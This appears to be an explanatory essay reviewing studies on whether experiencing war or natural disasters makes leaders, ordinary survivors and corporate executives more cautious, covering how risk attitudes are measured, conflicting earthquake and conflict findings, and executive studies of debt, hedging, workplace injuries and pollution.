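# Does direct experience of catastrophe make decision-makers more cautious with risky technology?

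## What does it mean to say that experience makes a decision-maker cautious?

Direct experience of a catastrophe means having lived through it, not just having read or heard about it. A catastrophe is an event with deaths or losses far beyond the ordinary, such as a war, a deadly natural disaster, a major accident or a financial collapse. Many people expect anyone who has lived through one to treat danger more carefully afterwards. This expectation matters most for people with power over dangerous things, such as heads of state, managers of reactors and airlines, and developers of powerful AI.

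Politicians have said that their experience of war informs their decisions. John Kerry, a decorated combat veteran of the Vietnam War, told American voters in 2004 that what he had learned in war would guide him as a wartime president. A year earlier, commentators had attributed French opposition to the invasion of Iraq to President Jacques Chirac's military service in Algeria, and Chirac agreed that Algeria had made him especially aware of the risks. Both examples come from *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012).

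The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the same appeal during the Cuban missile crisis. In his letter to President Kennedy of 26 October, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) recalled that he had taken part in two wars and knew a war to be over only "when it has rolled through cities and villages, everywhere sowing death and destruction." He said that Kennedy, also a military man, ought to understand. But he admitted in the same letter that Soviet weapons had already reached Cuba, so his experience of two wars had not stopped him from sending them. He was also trying to persuade Kennedy not to intercept Soviet ships, which gave him good reason to sound like someone who knew how destructive war is.

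Kaiser Wilhelm II, who led Germany into the First World War, is the opposite case. Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?*, use him to illustrate leaders who know the military and the use of force but have never faced death in battle. After the Sarajevo assassination in June 1914, he scribbled "now or never" on a report from Vienna, and on 5 July he promised Austria-Hungary full support even if Russia came to Serbia's aid. Yet on 28 July, according to 1914-1918-online's *Wilhelm II, German Emperor* (2016), he became frightened that Britain would join the war and briefly proposed that the Austrians halt at Belgrade. He retreated because he had come to expect a worse war, not because he remembered combat. Jimmy Carter, a nuclear submariner who saw no combat, also fits the type, but Ellis and colleagues concede that hardly anyone thinks of him as an aggressive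 president.

### Four kinds of caution

Part of the trouble with such examples is that "more cautious" can mean at least four things.

Experience can make a decision-maker cautious by changing their risk preference, which is how willing they are to accept a gamble at known odds. In an example from Hertwig and Wulff (2021), *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, a person chooses between losing 3 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble loses 3.2 on average, which is nearly the same, so the choice depends mostly on how the person feels about risking a large loss. Someone who used to gamble and now takes the certain loss has become more cautious in this sense. Psychologists treat risk preference as fairly stable, but Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, explains that they mean stability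 of rank order. People roughly keep their places relative to one another, but an economic crisis or a natural catastrophe may still shift their preferences, so a flood could make a whole town more cautious without changing which resident is the least cautious.

Caution can also come from a change in risk perception, which is how likely and how bad a person believes a harm to be. Suppose nobody states the odds of the gamble, and the person learns them by pressing a button that draws an outcome at random. If the chance of a loss is 10% on each press, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that ten presses never produce one. A person who has seen ten zeros will probably take the gamble, but that choice isn't evidence of a taste for risk. Wilhelm's alarm on 28 July also looks like a change in risk perception, since he had revised his estimate of who would fight.

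Caution can also mean attention to one particular hazard. Hertwig and Wulff point to South Koreans, who have lived with North Korean missile tests for more than three decades and are mostly unconcerned by them. Yet they responded quickly and forcefully to COVID-19, which many observers attribute to a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, that the authorities had mishandled. A person in Seoul could have become much warier of infection while staying entirely calm about missiles, a difference that a single score for "willingness to take risks" would not show.

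Finally, a person may become more skilled at handling danger, spotting trouble sooner and knowing what to do about it. Skill is hard to count as caution because it can lead people to take on harder tasks. An experienced pilot who lands in a crosswind that a beginner would avoid is not necessarily reckless, but she would seem bolder than the beginner if we only counted difficult landings.

### Why experience might push either way

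The most familiar explanation is memory. In *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise*, the economist Malmendier (2021) argues that strong emotion makes events easier to remember, and that people who have lived through an outcome act as if it were more likely to recur than it is, even when they know the true odds. She calls these experience effects and thinks experts are subject to them too. She cites John Barry, who had written a book on the 1918 influenza and knew that another pandemic would come eventually. He said of COVID-19 that understanding such a thing intellectually is one matter and "having it hit you is something quite different." She also argues that the effects are largely confined to the area where the experience occurred, so someone who lost money in shares may avoid shares but keep buying bonds as before. If she is right, memory makes people wary of one hazard, but not necessarily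 of risk in general.

Memory makes people overrate a danger that has struck them, but with rare dangers, people more often experience nothing happening, and long uneventful exposure makes them underrate the danger. Ayton, Bernile and colleagues (2020) note in *The Impact of Life Experiences on Risk Taking* that most people mostly experience an improbable event not happening, and so worry about it less than they should. The button-pressing example shows the same pattern, as does an engineer whose twenty years at a plant without an accident have all been reassuring.

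People who come through a disaster well may become either more cautious or less. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, suggest that the deaths in a natural disaster may make a child more sensitive to what risk can do, or that the child may learn to cope with danger, gain confidence and lose some fear. They suspect that moderate exposure makes people bolder and extreme exposure makes them more careful. Near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not, are even more ambiguous, because a person can take one either as a warning or as proof that the safeguards work.

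Another idea is imprinting, in which experience during a formative period has a lasting effect on later decisions. The term comes from the study of animals, where the standard example is ducklings following their mother. In *How does your early career imprint shape your future success?*, Tilcsik applies it to working life. People who move from education into a job, or into a very different job, are unusually open to influence for a while, and then their habits set. Someone who starts at a firm in bad times may become more averse to risk and remain so when the firm needs to take risks. On this view, whether an imprint is good or bad depends on how well it fits the conditions a person meets later.

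Researchers disagree about when the formative period falls. Bernile and colleagues use ages 5 to 15, Horowitz and Stam stress late adolescence and early adulthood, and Tilcsik allows for one at any career change. With so many possible windows, a researcher could find an imprint almost anywhere, so it matters whether a study fixed its window before looking at the data. Imprinting is also hard to reconcile with Malmendier's account, in which the effects of experience last for decades but recent experience weighs most and gradually displaces earlier experience. A leader who survived a bombing at ten and then governed through thirty peaceful years should still be marked by it if imprinting is right, but much less so if Malmendier is.

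The last mechanism is a growing sense of competence, which can develop without a catastrophe. Horowitz and Stam draw on the political scientist Alexander George's idea of a leader's sense of personal efficacy. The more leaders believe they know about a kind of situation, the less they doubt what to do about it, so military service may make force feel like a familiar tool. Samuel Huntington argued the opposite, that soldiers prepare for war but rarely favour it, in part because they are the ones who die in it. Horowitz and Stam try to reconcile the two views by separating service from combat. They suggest that training brings familiarity with force but only combat brings knowledge of the danger, which would make leaders who served without fighting the most likely to use force. Such leaders are hard to judge because their sense of competence and their actual skill both grow with practice but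 don't always match.

Together, these mechanisms can explain any result. Researchers can attribute survivors' caution to memory and their boldness to survival or practice. Ayton and colleagues admit that researchers have limited ability to predict which effect will appear in which circumstances. An explanation offered after the finding should therefore carry little weight unless the study also measured the mechanism, for instance by asking people how likely they thought the harm was.

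### What a study has to show

To show that experience causes caution, we need to compare survivors with people who resemble them in everything except the event. Comparing Khrushchev with Wilhelm doesn't isolate the effect of having seen war, because they also differed in upbringing, ideology, political system and available weapons. Bernile and colleagues compare chief executives from American counties where a disaster killed many people with others who were the same age at the time and came from spared counties within 100 miles. They also control for how deadly disasters were in each county from 1900 to 2010, because growing up in a place with many tornadoes differs from living through one.

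The exposure should also be something people did not choose. Few children choose the county they grow up in, but adults choose to join a rebellion, and often to join an army or get a pilot's licence. Those who do may already have been more willing to take risks. This is a form of selection effect, which is a difference between groups that comes from who enters or stays in them, not from what happened to them. Former rebels who become heads of state are a hard case. Most rebellions fail, as Ellis and colleagues point out, so joining one attracts people who are willing to take risks. Those who win and take power have also just learned that taking a large risk can succeed. Selection and experience would both make ex-rebels more willing to take risks, so we can't tell how much each contributes by comparing them with other leaders.

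Selection also happens after the event. People who died leave no later decisions to study, and an operator badly shaken by an accident may leave the industry, so a study of the colleagues who remain will understate the accident's effect. Voters and parties also select among veterans. Horowitz and Stam observe that Dwight Eisenhower became US president after the Second World War, while the more aggressive generals Curtis LeMay and Douglas MacArthur did not. If democracies tend to promote milder veterans, veterans in office will look restrained even if war made none of them more cautious. Horowitz and Stam reply, among other things, that selecting leaders for their military past would itself prove that the past matters. That reply seems weak, because it would prove only that voters think it matters, and voters can be wrong about how combat affects people.

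A study also needs a measure of the decision itself, because what leaders say about their own past is poor evidence, as Khrushchev's letter illustrates. Even careful measures differ in what they capture. Economists usually define risk preference as a tendency to accept more variable returns, whether gains or losses, and often test it with choices between lotteries. Psychologists define it as a tendency to do rewarding things that might cause harm, such as taking drugs, and many of them ask people to rate their own willingness to take risks. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, warn that the measures are not interchangeable. Two studies of the same disaster could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if neither made a mistake.

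Real decisions are less artificial than lotteries, but they can change for reasons other than a person's attitude to risk. Ayton and colleagues give the example of people who win larger lottery prizes and then smoke more, probably because they can afford more cigarettes and not because their attitude to risk has changed. After a catastrophe, a person who has lost a home or a business may seem more cautious when they have stopped investing simply for lack of money. An executive may also seem more cautious when they are only following new rules set by the regulator or the board.

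### Financial risk and safety risk

Much of the research on executives measures financial risk, the chance of losing money, for example through debt, acquisitions or volatile earnings. For dangerous technology, the greater concern is safety risk, the chance that people are injured or killed. Whether caution about one implies caution about the other is an open question, and psychologists have designed questionnaires on the assumption that it may not. *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale* (Weber, Blais and Betz, 2002) presents one that scores financial decisions separately from health and safety, recreational, ethical and social ones. UBC Sauder's *Domain Specific Risk Attitude (DoSpeRT)* lists sample items that include betting a day's income at the horse races and driving without a seat belt. Someone who survived a car crash might never again drive without a seat belt but still bet on horses.

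According to Mata and colleagues, people seem to have both a general appetite for risk and more specific appetites for particular areas of life. Evidence about financial caution may therefore help predict caution about safety, though how much is uncertain. In organisations, different people may bear the two kinds of risk, which questionnaires about individuals don't capture. Shareholders and lenders put up their money knowing that they might lose it, but workers and neighbours who bear a safety risk may have had no say, and later profits cannot make up for a death. The two kinds of caution can also conflict. A chief executive who avoids debt and builds up cash is financially careful, but some of that cash may have come from putting off maintenance.

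## Do people in general take fewer risks after a disaster or a war?

Economists have compared earthquake survivors with other people in dozens of studies. These comparisons are useful because few people choose to be in an earthquake. Their main drawback is that most measure willingness to gamble with money, so they provide direct evidence about financial risk but only indirect evidence about safety.

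### How researchers measure willingness to take risks

A Japanese household survey asks respondents whether they would buy a lottery ticket at each of eight prices, from 10 to 50,000 yen. The ticket has a 50% chance of paying 100,000 yen (about $1,000) and otherwise pays nothing. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) scores each person at the midpoint between the highest price they accept and the next price up. If those prices were 10,000 and 20,000 yen, the score would be 15,000, which is 35,000 less than the ticket's average payout of 50,000. That gap indicates how much the person dislikes the risk. Because the survey states the odds, someone who now expects more earthquakes has no obvious reason to think the ticket is a worse bet, so a change in the score should reflect risk preference more than risk perception.

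Other surveys ask about income. *Relative Deprivation*, a study of income inequality, describes one question that asks people to imagine they have a good job and can swap it for one that is equally likely to double their income or cut it by a third. Someone earning 3,000 a month would end up with either 6,000 or 2,000. People who accept are then asked about a possible cut of a half and then three-quarters, while people who refuse are asked about a quarter and then a tenth. Their answers sort them into six groups.

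Both questions are hypothetical. Some researchers instead pay people according to their choices, and others ask them to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

### Studies that find more caution

In October 2008, Cameron and Shah (2012, *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*) had about 1,550 adults in 120 villages in East Java, Indonesia, each choose one of six gambles for real money. Each gamble had two equally likely outcomes. The safest paid 10,000 rupiah, roughly a day's wage, for certain. The two riskiest paid 20,000 on average but could pay much less. People whose village had suffered an earthquake in the previous three years were 10 percentage points less likely to pick one of the two riskiest gambles, and for floods the difference was 6 points. Only about 17% of all players picked those gambles, so the differences equal about 58% and 35% of the overall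 rate.

The disasters were fairly small, and none killed anyone in the villages studied. In a later version of the paper, Cameron and Shah (2013) pool floods and earthquakes and find a fall of 41%. Only about a tenth of the villages had been hit, so the result depends on roughly a dozen places. It is striking that villagers were so cautious in a game about marbles after such modest events, but they had not lived through a catastrophe in the sense used here. The result could also reflect bolder people leaving after the disaster, but there is little support for this. About 5% of the sample moved away over the next two years, and people from stricken villages were no more likely to go.

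Typhoon Ketsana killed 182 people in Vietnam in September 2009. *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences* (Kiely and Sugastti, 2026) followed 572 heads of household who had rated their own willingness to take risks the year before the storm. Those who got more rain became more cautious. For every 30 millimetres or so of extra daily rainfall, their ratings fell by about a third of a point on a 0-to-10 scale after one year, and by about 0.4 points after four. These changes are small, since people's ratings typically differ by three points. The study has the advantage of comparing the same people before and after the storm, but it had to drop most of the original 2,197 households, mainly because a different family member had answered in some years.

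In the first year, people in the wetter Vietnamese villages also gambled less and spent a smaller share of their budget on drink and tobacco, but those changes didn't last. Four years on, they were spending more on insurance.

### Studies that find less caution

Hanaoka and colleagues had equally good data and found the opposite in men. They surveyed 3,221 people one or two months before the Great East Japan Earthquake of March 2011 and again ten or eleven months after it. Men who had felt stronger shaking became more willing to take risks, while women showed no reliable change. A tenfold increase in ground acceleration lowered men's measured aversion to risk by 5.3%, about half the gap between men and women before the earthquake. Men in the hardest-hit places also gambled and drank more, and the shift in men's risk preferences was still present after five years.

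More than 15,800 people died in that disaster, most of them in the tsunami. But only 6 of the 226 municipalities in the survey had any residents in the flooded area, and the survey included none of the 11 municipalities directly affected by the Fukushima nuclear accident. Most of these men had felt violent shaking but had not faced the tsunami. They may be better evidence about people who come through a danger with little loss than about people who lose their homes or families.

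That explanation doesn't work for the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. Ingwersen, Frankenberg and Thomas (2023), in *Evolution of Risk Aversion over Five Years after a Major Natural Disaster*, asked Indonesians to choose between hypothetical income streams. People directly exposed to the tsunami were more willing to take risks than those who were not, but the difference had gone a year later. *Revealing risk preferences* (2024) reports that about two months after Turkey's 2023 earthquake, heavily affected people also took more risks than a comparison group, and that women accounted for the increase.

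Studies of war disagree too. *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2024) reviews work by Voors and colleagues on about 200 people in 35 communities in Burundi, which had a civil war from 1993 to 2003. People with greater exposure to the war were moderately more risk-seeking, by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of exposure. Most other research on war points towards caution. *More than just a bad day?* cites studies that found more risk aversion after Kenya's post-election violence and among older people who had lived through a war as children.

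In Afghanistan, Callen and colleagues offered people some choices that included a sure payment and some that did not. As Giuliano and Spilimbergo describe the results, people tolerated risk mostly when every option was uncertain. Callen and colleagues think that fear makes people want certainty, probably because they feel a need for control. When people who had been exposed to violence recalled fear, their choices changed. A survivor's caution may therefore depend partly on whether something has just brought the event to mind, and a single test on an ordinary day could miss it. Cameron and Shah looked for the same preference for certainty in Java and did not find it. Villagers who had been through a disaster avoided the riskiest gambles, but they were no more likely than others to take the guaranteed 10,000 rupiah.

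### The average across studies

The fullest attempt to combine these results is *Stability of Risk Preferences in the Field* (Baumann, 2023), a master's thesis covering 58 papers on disasters, wars, economic crises and the COVID-19 pandemic. Baumann splits the papers into 66 results. People became less willing to take risks in 31 of them and more willing in 18. The other 17 were mixed or showed no effect.

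Baumann measures effects with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The thesis's headline average is −0.043, a very small fall in risk-seeking that would be about an eighth of a point on a 0-to-10 scale like the Vietnamese one. The main analysis gives −0.089 with every study included and −0.047 without one extreme result from Thailand, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The spread is more informative. Baumann estimates that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.72, a large drop in risk-taking, and 0.54, a substantial rise.

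Natural disasters also contribute little to the small average fall. Economic shocks had an average effect of −0.18, against −0.06 for conflict and −0.009 for natural disasters, and the last two are not reliably different from zero. Baumann's list suggests the same when sorted by type of event. Of the 32 results on natural disasters, 13 show more risk-taking and 11 show less (one of the 13 concerns chief executives, whom the next section covers). Of the eight on conflict, five show less risk-taking and two show more. Baumann's list doesn't support Giuliano and Spilimbergo's claim that studies usually find more risk aversion after a disaster, and it is longer than the handful of studies the two discuss.

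Baumann's student thesis is weak evidence for a conclusion about a whole field. Baumann coded the papers alone, under a supervisor who had co-written the Japanese earthquake study. Baumann also warns that the original papers control for such different things that their effect sizes are hard to compare, and trusts the direction of each result more than its size. *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences* (Constantino, d'Adda and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of these problems by using the same measures in 64 countries. It finds that recent disasters are associated with somewhat more risk aversion on average. Together, these results suggest that the average shift is small, probably towards caution, and of little use for predicting how any particular group will react.

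### Why the results disagree

The disagreement is hard to explain because even survivors of the same disaster differed in their attitudes to risk. After the 2004 tsunami, survivors in Thailand were more averse to risk, survivors in Sri Lanka were less averse, and survivors in Indonesia were less averse for about a year.

Lost income is one possible explanation, though it could make people either more or less cautious. A family with no savings left can't afford another loss, but it may also need a gain to recover. In Java, Cameron and Shah found that lost income explained some of the extra caution. In Turkey, a fall in income was associated with more risk-taking among both men and women. In Vietnam, the typhoon cost people money, but their mood explained the change in their attitudes better than their losses did.

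Severity looks like a better explanation at first. The villages in Java that were hit in 2005 had suffered some of the worst damage in the sample, and three years later their residents were still 16 percentage points less likely to choose a risky gamble. *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences in Indonesia* reports that earthquakes, which kill more people, affect survivors' risk preferences more than frequent but less deadly disasters do. Kibris and Uler found that men became more tolerant of risk the more they had been exposed to an environment of armed conflict, but that men with direct traumatic experience of violence were extremely risk averse. This fits the inverse-U pattern that Bernile and colleagues suspected, with risk-taking highest after moderate exposure.

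The inverse-U can't be a general rule about survivors, because it doesn't fit the Sri Lankan tsunami study that Baumann summarises. In that study, people who had suffered severe consequences such as injury, property damage or displacement became more willing to take risks, and those who had experienced the wave without such consequences did not change. In the conflict study, by contrast, severe exposure went with caution.

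Time since the event explains more. The increases in risk-taking in Turkey and Indonesia both appeared within the first year. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* reports that people who fled Hurricane Katrina in the United States were more tolerant of risk shortly after the storm and moderately more averse a year later. Baumann's averages also fit this pattern, at close to zero in the first year, −0.12 between one and five years, and close to zero again after that, although the differences between the periods could be due to chance. People might take more risks for a short time because of stress or because they have to rebuild. But the Japanese men were still more tolerant of risk after five years, and the Vietnamese were more cautious within a year.

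Researchers also disagree about how long any effect lasts. The Indonesian study of deadly disasters found that people were more risk averse for a decade, but *The Stability and Evolution of Risk Attitudes and Time Preferences* (Rockmore, 2021) found that the effects of a 2006 earthquake in the same country had vanished within eight years. *Scarred by Nature* (Gavresi and Sintos, 2025) reports that people who experienced a disaster between the ages of 18 and 25 were more risk averse later in life, as imprinting would predict. In research on the Korean War, however, the effect was strongest in people who had been four to eight years old at the time.

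Many of these studies find differences between men and women, but not in a consistent direction. Men became more tolerant of risk in Japan, while women did in Turkey and after Katrina. When researchers split a sample in two, one half will often show a stronger effect by chance, so the studies may conflict because some of these differences aren't real. Findings on national wealth also conflict. Kiely and Sugastti note that survivors tend to become more tolerant of risk in rich countries and less tolerant in poor ones, with the Indonesian tsunami study as an exception. Baumann's comparison of Western, industrialised samples with others doesn't show this pattern, although it also includes economic crises and the pandemic.

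The explanation with the most direct evidence is that survivors expect another disaster. When Cameron and Shah asked villagers how likely one was in the next twelve months, those who had recently been hit gave unrealistically high odds and expected severe damage. Their expectations took about five years to return to normal. An idea called background risk links these expectations to how people gamble with marbles. Someone who thinks they may soon lose their house already carries a large risk they can't avoid, so they turn down other risks. Experiments give this idea mixed support at best, and *Background uncertainty does not increase risk aversion in decision making* reports a negative result.

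The typhoon study counts against it more directly. People in the wetter villages expected more storms at first, but that expectation faded while their caution persisted, and controlling for their storm forecasts did not reduce the effect on caution. Controlling for pessimism about their own future well-being reduced it considerably. Kiely and Sugastti therefore favour a psychological explanation, such as fear or a sense of vulnerability. They may be right, but a gloomy person might give low answers to questions about both risk-taking and future well-being in the same interview, so the correlation doesn't prove that pessimism caused the caution.

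Finally, some of the disagreement comes from how studies measure risk-taking. In *Exposure to Traumatic Events and Financial Risk Attitudes*, Bucciol, Robone and Zarri (2026) gave several tests to 1,827 Italians. Among men who believed they controlled their own lives, those who had recently had cancer, a heart attack or a stroke were more likely to choose the riskiest option in a game for money, but less likely to own risky investments.

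### When the old hazard and the new one match

All of these studies test whether one kind of danger changes people's attitude to another kind of gamble. Researchers could also observe how people who had lived through the first COVID-19 outbreak, in the Chinese province of Hubei, behaved towards the same disease. *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase in social distancing* compares them with people from the rest of China and finds that they kept a greater distance from others.

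The researchers also tested general attitudes to risk with a game. A player decides how many of 100 boxes to collect. Each box adds to the winnings, but one hides a bomb that destroys them all. Collecting 50 boxes gives a 50% chance of keeping 50 units, or 25 on average. Collecting 80 gives only a 20% chance of keeping 80, or 16 on average. Fifty is the best number for a player who cares only about average winnings, and lower numbers show caution. The average player collected 42. People from Hubei did not differ from the others in this game, and they did not differ reliably when they rated their own attitude to risk.

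So they had become warier of infection but not of risk in general, much like the South Koreans after MERS. Hubei had also been through an exceptionally strict lockdown, so some of the extra distance they kept may have been a habit left over from the rules.

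## Do executives who lived through natural disasters run more cautious companies?

Most of the survivors described so far answered survey questions or gambled for small sums. Chief executives make much larger decisions about borrowing, takeovers and working conditions, and company records show what they chose. Researchers have therefore compared executives who grew up in places struck by disaster with those who did not. Most of these studies cover financial risk, though a few cover injuries and pollution.

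### The inverse-U pattern

Most later studies borrow their method from Bernile and colleagues, who traced the birthplaces of 1,508 US-born chief executives. These executives ran companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies, between 1992 and 2012. For each executive, the researchers calculated the death rate from floods, tornadoes, earthquakes and other natural disasters in the birth county when the executive was 5 to 15 years old. They classed executives from counties with no such deaths as unexposed, the tenth with the highest death rates as extremely exposed, and the rest as moderately exposed.

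The middle group is very broad. About two-thirds of the executives came from a county where a disaster killed someone during those ten years, almost the same share as among Americans in general. One storm death is enough to place an executive in this group, even in a county of a million people where a child might never have heard about it. "Moderate exposure" can therefore mean a fairly ordinary American childhood. Only the extreme group is likely to include many people who lived through a catastrophe.

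Across the sample, companies' debt averaged 25.4% of their assets. Compared with companies under unexposed executives, those under moderately exposed executives had debt ratios 3.4 percentage points higher, and those under extremely exposed executives had ratios 3.7 points lower. For a company with $10 billion in assets, the gap between moderate and extreme exposure is about $710 million of debt. The researchers had suspected this inverse-U pattern.

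Other decisions followed the same pattern. Moderately exposed executives held 1.2 cents less cash per dollar of assets than unexposed ones, while extremely exposed executives held 2.2 cents more. The chance of announcing a takeover in a given year averaged 30%, and was 6.1 percentage points higher after moderate exposure and 8.1 points lower after extreme exposure. Moderately exposed executives were also more likely to buy companies in unrelated industries, and investors reacted worse to their deals. Their companies went bankrupt more often too, with a yearly risk about two percentage points higher than in the extreme group. The average risk in the sample was 1%.

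These figures come from comparing each company with itself under different chief executives, a method economists call firm fixed effects. The comparison matters because a cautious company may hire cautious people. If a utility borrows little whoever runs it, its low debt isn't evidence about its current executive. The method can't correct for a company that changes direction and picks a new executive to suit.

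Bernile and colleagues compared executives from neighbouring counties. Those from counties that had suffered a major disaster ran companies with less debt, more cash, fewer takeovers and steadier share prices. This is good evidence for caution after severe disasters, but it doesn't test whether moderate exposure makes executives bolder, which is the other half of the inverse-U. The comparison group includes anyone who escaped a major disaster, so it may contain many moderately exposed executives. If those executives are unusually bold, their boldness accounts for part of the gap.

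In a placebo test, the researchers gave every executive a random birth county and repeated the analysis 500 times. About 5% of the results were statistically significant, as expected by chance alone, so the statistical method is unlikely to have produced the real pattern. But the test can't show that the disaster itself mattered, because counties hit by disasters may differ from others in ways that also shape children.

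Changes of chief executive for reasons unrelated to the company's performance come closest to an experiment. Of 678 changes in the sample, 85 met that condition and had enough data, and only 41 of those brought in someone with a different exposure type. Debt rose by about two percentage points more when the new executive's childhood predicted more risk-taking than when it predicted less, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Takeovers and share-price volatility shifted reliably in the expected direction, but cash did not. As Bernile and colleagues concede, the board still chose the successor, and a board that wanted to borrow more could have looked for someone bold.

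### Birthplace is a rough guide to experience

Bernile and colleagues inferred executives' exposure to disasters from their place and year of birth rather than asking them, assuming they stayed in their birth county until they were 15. In a summary of the research, they use Apple as an example. The company had no long-term debt for most of Steve Jobs's time in charge and took on debt under Tim Cook. Disasters killed more people in San Francisco, where Jobs was born, than in Cook's birthplace of Mobile, Alabama, during the years the study counted for each man. But Jobs spent most of his childhood in and around Mountain View, and Cook went to school in Robertsdale, both outside the men's birth counties.

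The error may be large. Adra, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Life Disaster Exposure and the Investment Response to Monetary Policy*, looked for the county where each executive grew up. For the period up to 2012, they classed 52% of executives as exposed based on that county, but 64.5% based on the county of birth. The choice of county therefore changed the classification of at least one executive in eight.

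Bernile and colleagues argue that errors of this kind are more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one, and they have some support for this. About three-quarters of their executives had received a Social Security number, usually at around 15, in the state where they were born. These executives are less likely to have moved away, and the results were stronger among them. Still, some may have moved between counties within the state, and a child who never moved could have been thirty miles from a deadly flood and seen none of it.

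### Later studies of financial risk

Adra and colleagues tested the inverse-U on a decision that Bernile and colleagues had not examined. They tracked how much 447 companies invested after the US central bank unexpectedly loosened or tightened monetary policy. In the two years after a typical surprise loosening, companies under unexposed executives invested about 2.1% of their existing capital in response, while those under moderately exposed executives invested about 4.4%. After a surprise tightening, companies under unexposed executives cut investment by about 2.6% of capital, while those under moderately exposed executives cut it by about 0.6%.

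Executives with extreme exposure did not show this boldness, but they were not reliably more cautious than unexposed executives after a loosening. This pattern is weaker than the original inverse-U, in which extremely exposed executives were the most cautious. Moderately exposed executives were also more likely to lose their jobs after these surprises, which suggests that some boards thought those executives had taken too much risk.

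Li, Sun and Zeng (2026), in *CEOs’ early-life disaster experiences and corporate hedging activities*, found that executives who had lived through disasters were more cautious, with no inverse-U pattern. They searched annual reports from 1,191 companies between 1993 and 2020 for mentions of derivatives, contracts that companies buy to hedge, or protect themselves, against changes in interest rates, exchange rates or commodity prices. The odds of using interest-rate or currency derivatives were 2.39 times as high for executives who had been through at least one natural disaster between the ages of 5 and 15 as for other executives.

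The 2.39 figure applies to the odds of hedging. About 69% of the companies used these derivatives, which is odds of roughly 2.2 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.39 gives 5.3 to 1, so a company with an average chance of hedging would go from 69% to about 84%, a big increase but not a doubling. The researchers also looked for the inverse-U, but they report that hedging rose steadily with the intensity of exposure and that the number of deaths made no reliable difference. Hedging under these executives was also associated with lower company value, so their caution may have cost shareholders money.

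A third study, *How Early Trauma Shapes CEO Risk Appetite for Public Debt* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined borrowing under 687 chief executives, 80 of whom had experienced a disaster between the ages of 5 and 15. Bonds and similar public debt made up 54% of the average company's borrowing, and the share was 7.4 percentage points higher under the exposed executives. The share borrowed from banks was lower by almost as much. Banks watch borrowers closely and attach conditions to loans, which is harder for scattered bondholders. The researchers conclude that disaster survivors want more freedom and accept more risk.

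There is reason to doubt that conclusion. In an endnote, the researchers report that the effect disappeared when they compared each company with itself over time. They attribute this to how rarely the companies in their sample changed chief executive. They may be right, but we would also expect the effect to disappear if companies that already relied on bonds happened to hire these people. The result had passed a placebo test much like the one Bernile and colleagues ran, so passing such a test does little to establish cause.

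The other problem is that a preference for bonds doesn't clearly indicate a preference for risk. Bernile and colleagues suggest that bond investors may turn away the riskiest companies, which then have to borrow from banks. If so, borrowing more through bonds could be a sign of a *safer* company. Li and colleagues found the largest shift towards bonds after the most severe disasters, where the inverse-U predicts caution, so their finding contradicts the inverse-U unless a shift towards bonds is a sign of caution.

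Yiwei Li co-wrote both the hedging study and the debt study. The hedging study cites Bernile and colleagues as showing that executives exposed to disasters borrow less and make fewer takeovers. The debt study cites the same work as showing that they borrow more and make more takeovers. Each study cites only the half of the inverse-U that fits its own result.

### Workers and the environment

Workplace injuries are better evidence about safety than borrowing decisions, which mostly put investors' money at risk. According to Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*, Yetaotao Qiu, Michel Magnan and Yu Wang studied more than 500 chief executives of large American companies between 2002 and 2011. They identified the counties where the executives had lived between the ages of 5 and 15, and compared the injury figures the executives'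 companies had to report to the federal safety regulator.

According to a Claims Journal article on the study, the exposed executives were the 10% whose home counties had suffered the most economic damage. Their companies reported about 24% fewer injuries per hour worked than comparable companies. They were also more likely to invest in health and safety programmes and to ease heavy workloads. The effect was strongest where the executive had more power relative to the board, where unions were weak and where the company was under pressure to meet profit targets.

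This is the most relevant result in the group for dangerous technology, and 24% is a large difference. The changes in spending and workload make it more believable because they could plausibly reduce injuries. But companies report their own injury figures, so some of the gap could reflect differences in reporting. Injury rates also mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and strains, so a chemical plant can have a low rate and still be at risk of an explosion.

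Qiu, Magnan and Wang report that aversion to risk does not explain their result. They suggest that surviving a disaster in childhood makes people more empathetic and more responsible towards others. O'Sullivan, Zolotoy and Fan (2021) had proposed a similar explanation in *CEO early-life disaster experience and corporate social performance*, drawing on research into post-traumatic growth, the idea that people who struggle through a terrible event can come to value others more. They found that companies run by such executives had better social performance, and argued that the effect would be stronger on avoiding harm than on doing good.

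Evidence on pollution fits that prediction. *CEO's Early-life Experience of Disasters and Corporate Environmental Performance*, by Liao, Nguyen and Truong, covers 264 chief executives and uses a commercial rating that lists up to seven environmental "strengths" and seven "concerns" for each company. Executives whose birth county had a fatal disaster when they were 5 to 15 led companies with fewer concerns. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, or about 0.3 of a concern for a company rated on all seven. Strengths did not differ. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which raised the cost of environmental carelessness, these executives' companies also had fewer concerns than others.

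Liao and colleagues used ratings rather than counts of spills or leaks. When they separated the concerns behind the ratings, companies run by executives who had lived through disasters had fewer regulatory problems, emissions concerns and climate concerns. They found no difference in hazardous waste, which is probably the category closest to safety risk. They also compared different companies within the same industry rather than the same company over time, so cleaner companies may have hired these executives.

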